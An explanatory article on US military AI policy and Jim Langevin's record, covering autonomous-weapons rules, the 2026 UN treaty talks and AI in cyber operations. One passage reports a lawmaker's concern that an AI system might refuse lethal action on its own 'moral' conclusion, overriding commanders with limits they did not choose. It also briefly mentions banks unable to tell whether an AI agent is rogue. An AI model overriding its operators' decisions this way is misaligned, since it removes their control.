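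Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat and former Marine who sat on Langevin's subcommittee, wanted faster adoption of military AI but also more restraint. In the second half of 2022, he said at the Hudson Institute think tank that every new weapon should use AI or be able to add it. "The reality is that robots fly planes better in most cases," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *HASC lawmaker Seth Moulton urges faster adoption*. He also thought AI weapons might become more dangerous than nuclear ones, and that the United States was doing "next to nothing" to set international rules.

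Moulton argued for rules on grounds of military advantage as well as ethics. Without an agreement, he said, the United States would restrain its weapons more than China would, and China's would probably be more lethal. He agreed that the disadvantage Lynch described existed and wanted a treaty to remove it. Langevin had the same worry in 2021 but did not name a remedy. DefenseScoop noted that some officials and outside observers doubted China and Russia would follow such rules.

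By 2026, at least one member of Congress worried that the software itself could be too restrained. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable, Newsday reported, Virginia Republican John McGuire raised theகconcern that an AI system could keep US forces from taking lethal action because the model had reached a "moral" conclusion against it. Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari had the opposite concern there, about the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran.

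McGuire's worry is compatible with the directive's reasoning. If commanders are to exercise judgment over force, a model that overrides their decisions is a problem whether it fires or refuses to fire. But a refusal can also carry out a commander's judgment, as when a weapon holds its fire near a hospital because of a limit the commander set and understands. The danger McGuire described comes from limits that commanders did not choose or could not predict.

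### The Pentagon's rules in late 2026

The Pentagon is now moving toward autonomy much faster than in Langevin's time. In June 2026 Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, described it as the military's 12th combatant command, the top level of headquarters for running operations. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

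In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions and warned that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions determine which weapons need senior review. It is unclear whether the Pentagon will rewrite the directive for the new command. The standing of the five principles is also uncertain, although the directive's 2023 revision required AI in weapons to follow them.

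### The UN talks and the case for a treaty

A binding treaty would answer Lynch's objection, since every country that joined would accept the same limits. Supporters also raise accountability, as in the headline of Stanciuc's (2026) report on the talks, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. They consider the matter urgent. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that more than 100 countries pushed for a binding agreement in November 2026, citing AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

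Verification is the main difficulty in restricting autonomous weapons. A drone that needs a person's approval before attacking may look identical to one that doesn't, and an operator might be able to switch between the two modes with a software setting. In its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised against a worldwide ban, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify one or that Russia and China would comply. Langevin predicted that the report would be "foundational and enduring," but he did not say whether he agreed with its advice against a ban.

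Supporters of a treaty have a precedent in the same UN convention, whose members agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people. Such lasers were not yet in wide use, and armies had little need of them. Autonomous weapons are already in combat and are far more useful, so governments would be giving up more.

The talks that Work had recommended to Langevin in 2020 reached a decision point in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarized Guardian reporting. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. Russia objected and held its position through an all-night session. Moulton had wanted the United States to lead the agreement, but Mills wrote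 that it and Israel also opposed a binding treaty.

The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment to restrain the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Under its mandate, countries are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, Bot Mutiny reported. They have until 2028, and Russia will still be able to block whatever they draft.

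## AI in cyber attack and defense

Cybersecurity was Langevin's main subject in Congress, but he said little in public about how AI would change it. His fullest statement on the question came in August 2025, more than two years after he left office. Before that, he usually mentioned AI and cyber operations together without discussing how one would affect the other.

### His statements in Congress

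In early 2020, shortly before the Cyberspace Solarium Commission published its report, Langevin spoke at length on Forcepoint's podcast episode *Congressman Jim Langevin*. He expected the report to make about 75 recommendations. He complained that Congress could not act quickly when it learned of a weakness because about 80 committees and subcommittees shared oversight of cybersecurity. He also discussed suppliers, elections and stolen personal data, but not AI.

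The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *March 2020 CSC Report* (2020) calls its strategy "layered cyber deterrence." The United States would promote responsible behavior with its allies, deny attackers the benefits of an attack, and penalize those who attacked anyway. AI could help deny those benefits, for instance by finding weaknesses before an enemy does, but the strategy does not depend on it. Congress had set up a separate commission for AI in the same defense act. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Langevin thanked Schmidt in March 2021 for making sure the two commissions worked together and for championing some of the Solarium proposals, which he did not name.

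That year he told Federal News Network that Cyber Command probably needed more national mission teams, because the United States was doing more "defending forward," which means disrupting attackers on foreign networks before they reach American ones. AI was also on his agenda for the subcommittee, but he discussed the teams only in terms of how many were needed. His Lawfare author page highlights his cyber bills, most recently the National Cyber Director Act, and does not mention AI.

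The April 2022 hearing was Langevin's best opportunity to discuss AI in cyber attack and defense with the officials in charge, but he asked about the rules for cyber operations, the number of teams and their training. When Mike Johnson asked how Cyber Command was using AI to defend the Pentagon's networks, Nakasone described an Army experiment in which software found vulnerabilities and patched them automatically. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, he called this a good example of "not having to have a human in the loop" and said the work was at an early stage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber systems, so it would not have required a person to approve each patch.

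Johnson then asked for the most promising uses of AI. Nakasone said there were many but preferred to discuss them in another setting. Langevin did not pursue the subject in the open hearing, but he may have done so in the closed session, which the subcommittee entered about an hour after the hearing began.

### Why AI could help either side

At the March 2021 hearing, Gilman Louie argued that the country's dependence on digital systems made it vulnerable to adversaries already using AI to improve their cyber attacks. "We need AI-enabled cyber defenses to protect against AI-enabled cyber attacks," he said. Work made the same argument about the armed forces as a whole. Langevin's opening statement was about using data in combat rather than defending networks.

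Louie's argument is mainly about speed. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider read data or take control. Finding one used to take a skilled person days or weeks of reading code and testing guesses. An AI system can do this continuously and on many programs at once, so the search takes less effort for everyone.

Defenders have some advantages in that search. A software maker has the original code and can check it before release, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and customers remain exposed to known flaws until they install the fixes. If a hospital needs six weeks to test a fix on its equipment, an attacker who finds the flaw during that time can use it against the hospital until the fix is installed.

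Someone who has broken into a network still has to learn how it is laid out and reach something valuable, which takes time and gives the staff a chance to notice. An AI agent can shorten that time and work on many networks at once. Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, described an extreme case at a March 2025 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*. He warned that a very advanced AI might find and exploit enough weaknesses to disable an enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. A country that believed its rival was close to having this capability would have a reason to act first.

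AI can also help defenders spot intruders by learning what normal activity on a network looks like and flagging departures from it, such as an account that suddenly copies thousands of files at night. David Ferris of the AI company Cohere said at the same hearing that this could provide early warnings and free people to make strategic decisions.

False alarms limit the benefit. Suppose a network records a million events a day and ten are hostile. A detector that catches nearly all ten but wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand will raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about ten are real. Someone has to sort them, or the software has to act on its own, which will sometimes cut off a legitimate user.

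Louie was right that people cannot keep up with automated attacks by hand. But some defenses against AI do not require AI. Installing updates promptly, keeping critical equipment on separate networks and testing backups all limit the damage from any intruder. Langevin had made a similar point in the 2020 podcast, saying that good "cyber hygiene" could mitigate a high percentage of vulnerabilities.

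### The strategy for the information environment

One of Langevin's 2021 amendments required the Pentagon to write a strategy for competing in the information environment, "with due consideration of how AI enables information operations," according to his press release on Vote Smart. The information environment includes the people who receive and act on information as well as the networks that carry it. An information operation is an attempt to influence what those people believe or decide. It may use a cyber attack, for example to steal and publish documents, but it can also use ordinary social media accounts.

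Schmidt told the subcommittee in September 2020 that most of the disinformation campaigns he had examined were the work of large groups of "presumably poorly paid and badly managed Russians," according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. He said machine learning could spread such campaigns much more widely. The following March, Louie asked for a task force and a 24-hour operations center to confront disinformation. He also warned that adversaries were collecting data on Americans to tailor attempts to manipulate or coerce individuals.

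Langevin's amendment was broader than Louie's proposal because a strategy to "compete" could cover American influence operations as well as defense against foreign ones. The press release did not specify how the Pentagon should divide its effort between the two or limit its own use of AI.

At the April 2022 hearing, Seth Moulton asked Nakasone whether such operations belonged in Cyber Command or elsewhere in the Pentagon. Nakasone replied that they were already in his command, and that pairing them with cyber operations made the cyber operations more effective. Moulton objected that it made no sense to him to bury them there, since cyber was only one of many ways to deliver information. In a written answer afterward, Plumb said the department was reviewing its strategy for the information environment and, for the first time, its capabilities in the field. He mentioned neither AI nor Langevin's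 amendment, so his answer does not show that the amendment had any effect.

### One workforce or two

José-Marie Griffiths argued in 2020 that the government should keep its AI and cyber workforces distinct. There is a practical case for this, since a network defender needs to know how intruders behave and how to keep a system running during an attack, while an AI specialist prepares data, trains models and measures their errors. An agency that counts both as "cyber" staff can fill its vacancies and still have nobody who can build or test a model.

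Langevin tended to speak of AI and cybersecurity together. At the September 2020 hearing he thanked Griffiths for hosting him and other Solarium commissioners two weeks earlier, when they released a paper on the federal cybersecurity workforce. He said universities were vital for educating the people needed to meet "the AI and cybersecurity challenges" of the coming decades. He did not address how agencies should organize these recruits, so his remark is compatible with Griffiths's view.

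The separation has become harder to maintain now that AI can write code. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former programmer, said at the 2025 Senate hearing that AI could now supplement many of the programming skills that Cyber Command's staff use every day in attack and defense. She wanted a new kind of cyber workforce centered on AI skills. Griffiths's distinction still makes sense for specialists, but most network defenders will need to know when to trust an AI tool and how to check its output.

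### His statements after Congress

Langevin still treated cyber defense and AI as separate subjects in his first job announcement after leaving Congress. In April 2023, Rhode Island Governor Dan McKee chose him to lead a new cybersecurity institute at Rhode Island College, subject to funding. Langevin said its students would learn to protect sensitive information from attack and to develop AI "to solve complex problems across various industries," as quoted in NewsRadio RI's *Langevin To Lead New Effort Against Cyber Terrorism* (2023).

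McKee created a state AI task force in 2024 and made Langevin its chairman. In Rhode Island College's *RIC Prof. Tim Henry Joins Former Congressman Langevin*, Langevin said its work would help the state "maximize the benefits of AI, while minimizing the downsides." When the task force published its recommendations, he spoke about jobs and about making sure the state used unbiased data and algorithms, according to Ocean State Media's *How Rhode Island plans to harness the power of artificial intelligence*. Neither statement concerned cyber operations.

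In August 2025, the host of the security podcast We're In! asked Langevin how AI would affect the balance between cyber offense and defense (*Cybersecurity as a Bipartisan Cause*, 2025). Langevin, by then distinguished chair at the institute, expected AI to improve cybersecurity and said it was already detecting anomalies faster. He also expected "bad actors" to use it to get around protections. "We just hope that there's more of an upside than downside," he said, according to the transcript. He agreed with the host that it was too early to tell which side would gain more.

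Langevin's example of AI's benefits was a digital twin, a virtual model of a physical or computer system. Defenders who can compare a network with such a model in real time can see which problems need attention first. The example concerns detection once an intruder has started to act. He did not discuss AI that finds flaws in software, or whether the United States should use AI in its own attacks.

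Earlier in the interview, Langevin said that AI would help reduce vulnerabilities but that "you still need the people." He was criticizing budget and staff cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. The false-alarm problem supports his point, since a detector is of limited use if nobody can investigate what it finds. He also had a business interest in the subject, telling the host that he was advising several firms, including an investment group that backs young cybersecurity and AI companies.

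That October the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, named him chair of its Center on Cyber and Technology Innovation. His statement in the press release from FDD (2025) praised the center's cyber scholars and Samantha Ravich, his predecessor as chair and former Solarium colleague, but did not mention AI.

### Evidence from 2026

On November 17, 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) and Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) asked the White House for a national effort on AI-enabled threats. Rounds had helped Langevin create the post of national cyber director. Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, reported that the senators cited recent cases in which AI had found obscure software bugs and powered intrusions in Japan. These cases support Langevin's expectation that "bad actors" would use AI, but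 they do not show whether attackers have gained more from it than defenders.

The senators also raised banks' concerns about AI agents that access customers' accounts. Several US banks have said they cannot tell whether such an agent is rogue or working for the customer. This is a problem for the kind of detection Langevin described in 2025, because a legitimate agent may behave as unusually as an intruder.

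The faster discovery of flaws also complicates one of Langevin's oldest proposals. He said in the 2025 podcast that when he started in cybersecurity, he wanted companies to share information about attacks "at network speed." That works well for warning others about an intruder, but news of an unfixed flaw also helps attackers until the repair is ready. His other proposal fits flaws better. He wanted every agency and business to give outside researchers a way to report problems privately, and to have someone who would respond to the reports and fix the problems.

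Cantwell and Rounds were most concerned about how long repairs take. They wrote that AI finds weaknesses and helps attackers exploit them faster than many organizations can respond. Even when a fix exists, they said, testing and installing it across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services.

The automatic patching that Nakasone described in 2022 could shorten that delay, at least on networks where one organization controls the machines and can undo a bad fix. It is harder to use in a hospital or power plant, where a faulty update could itself interrupt service. Staff there would still need to test each repair, however quickly AI found the flaw.
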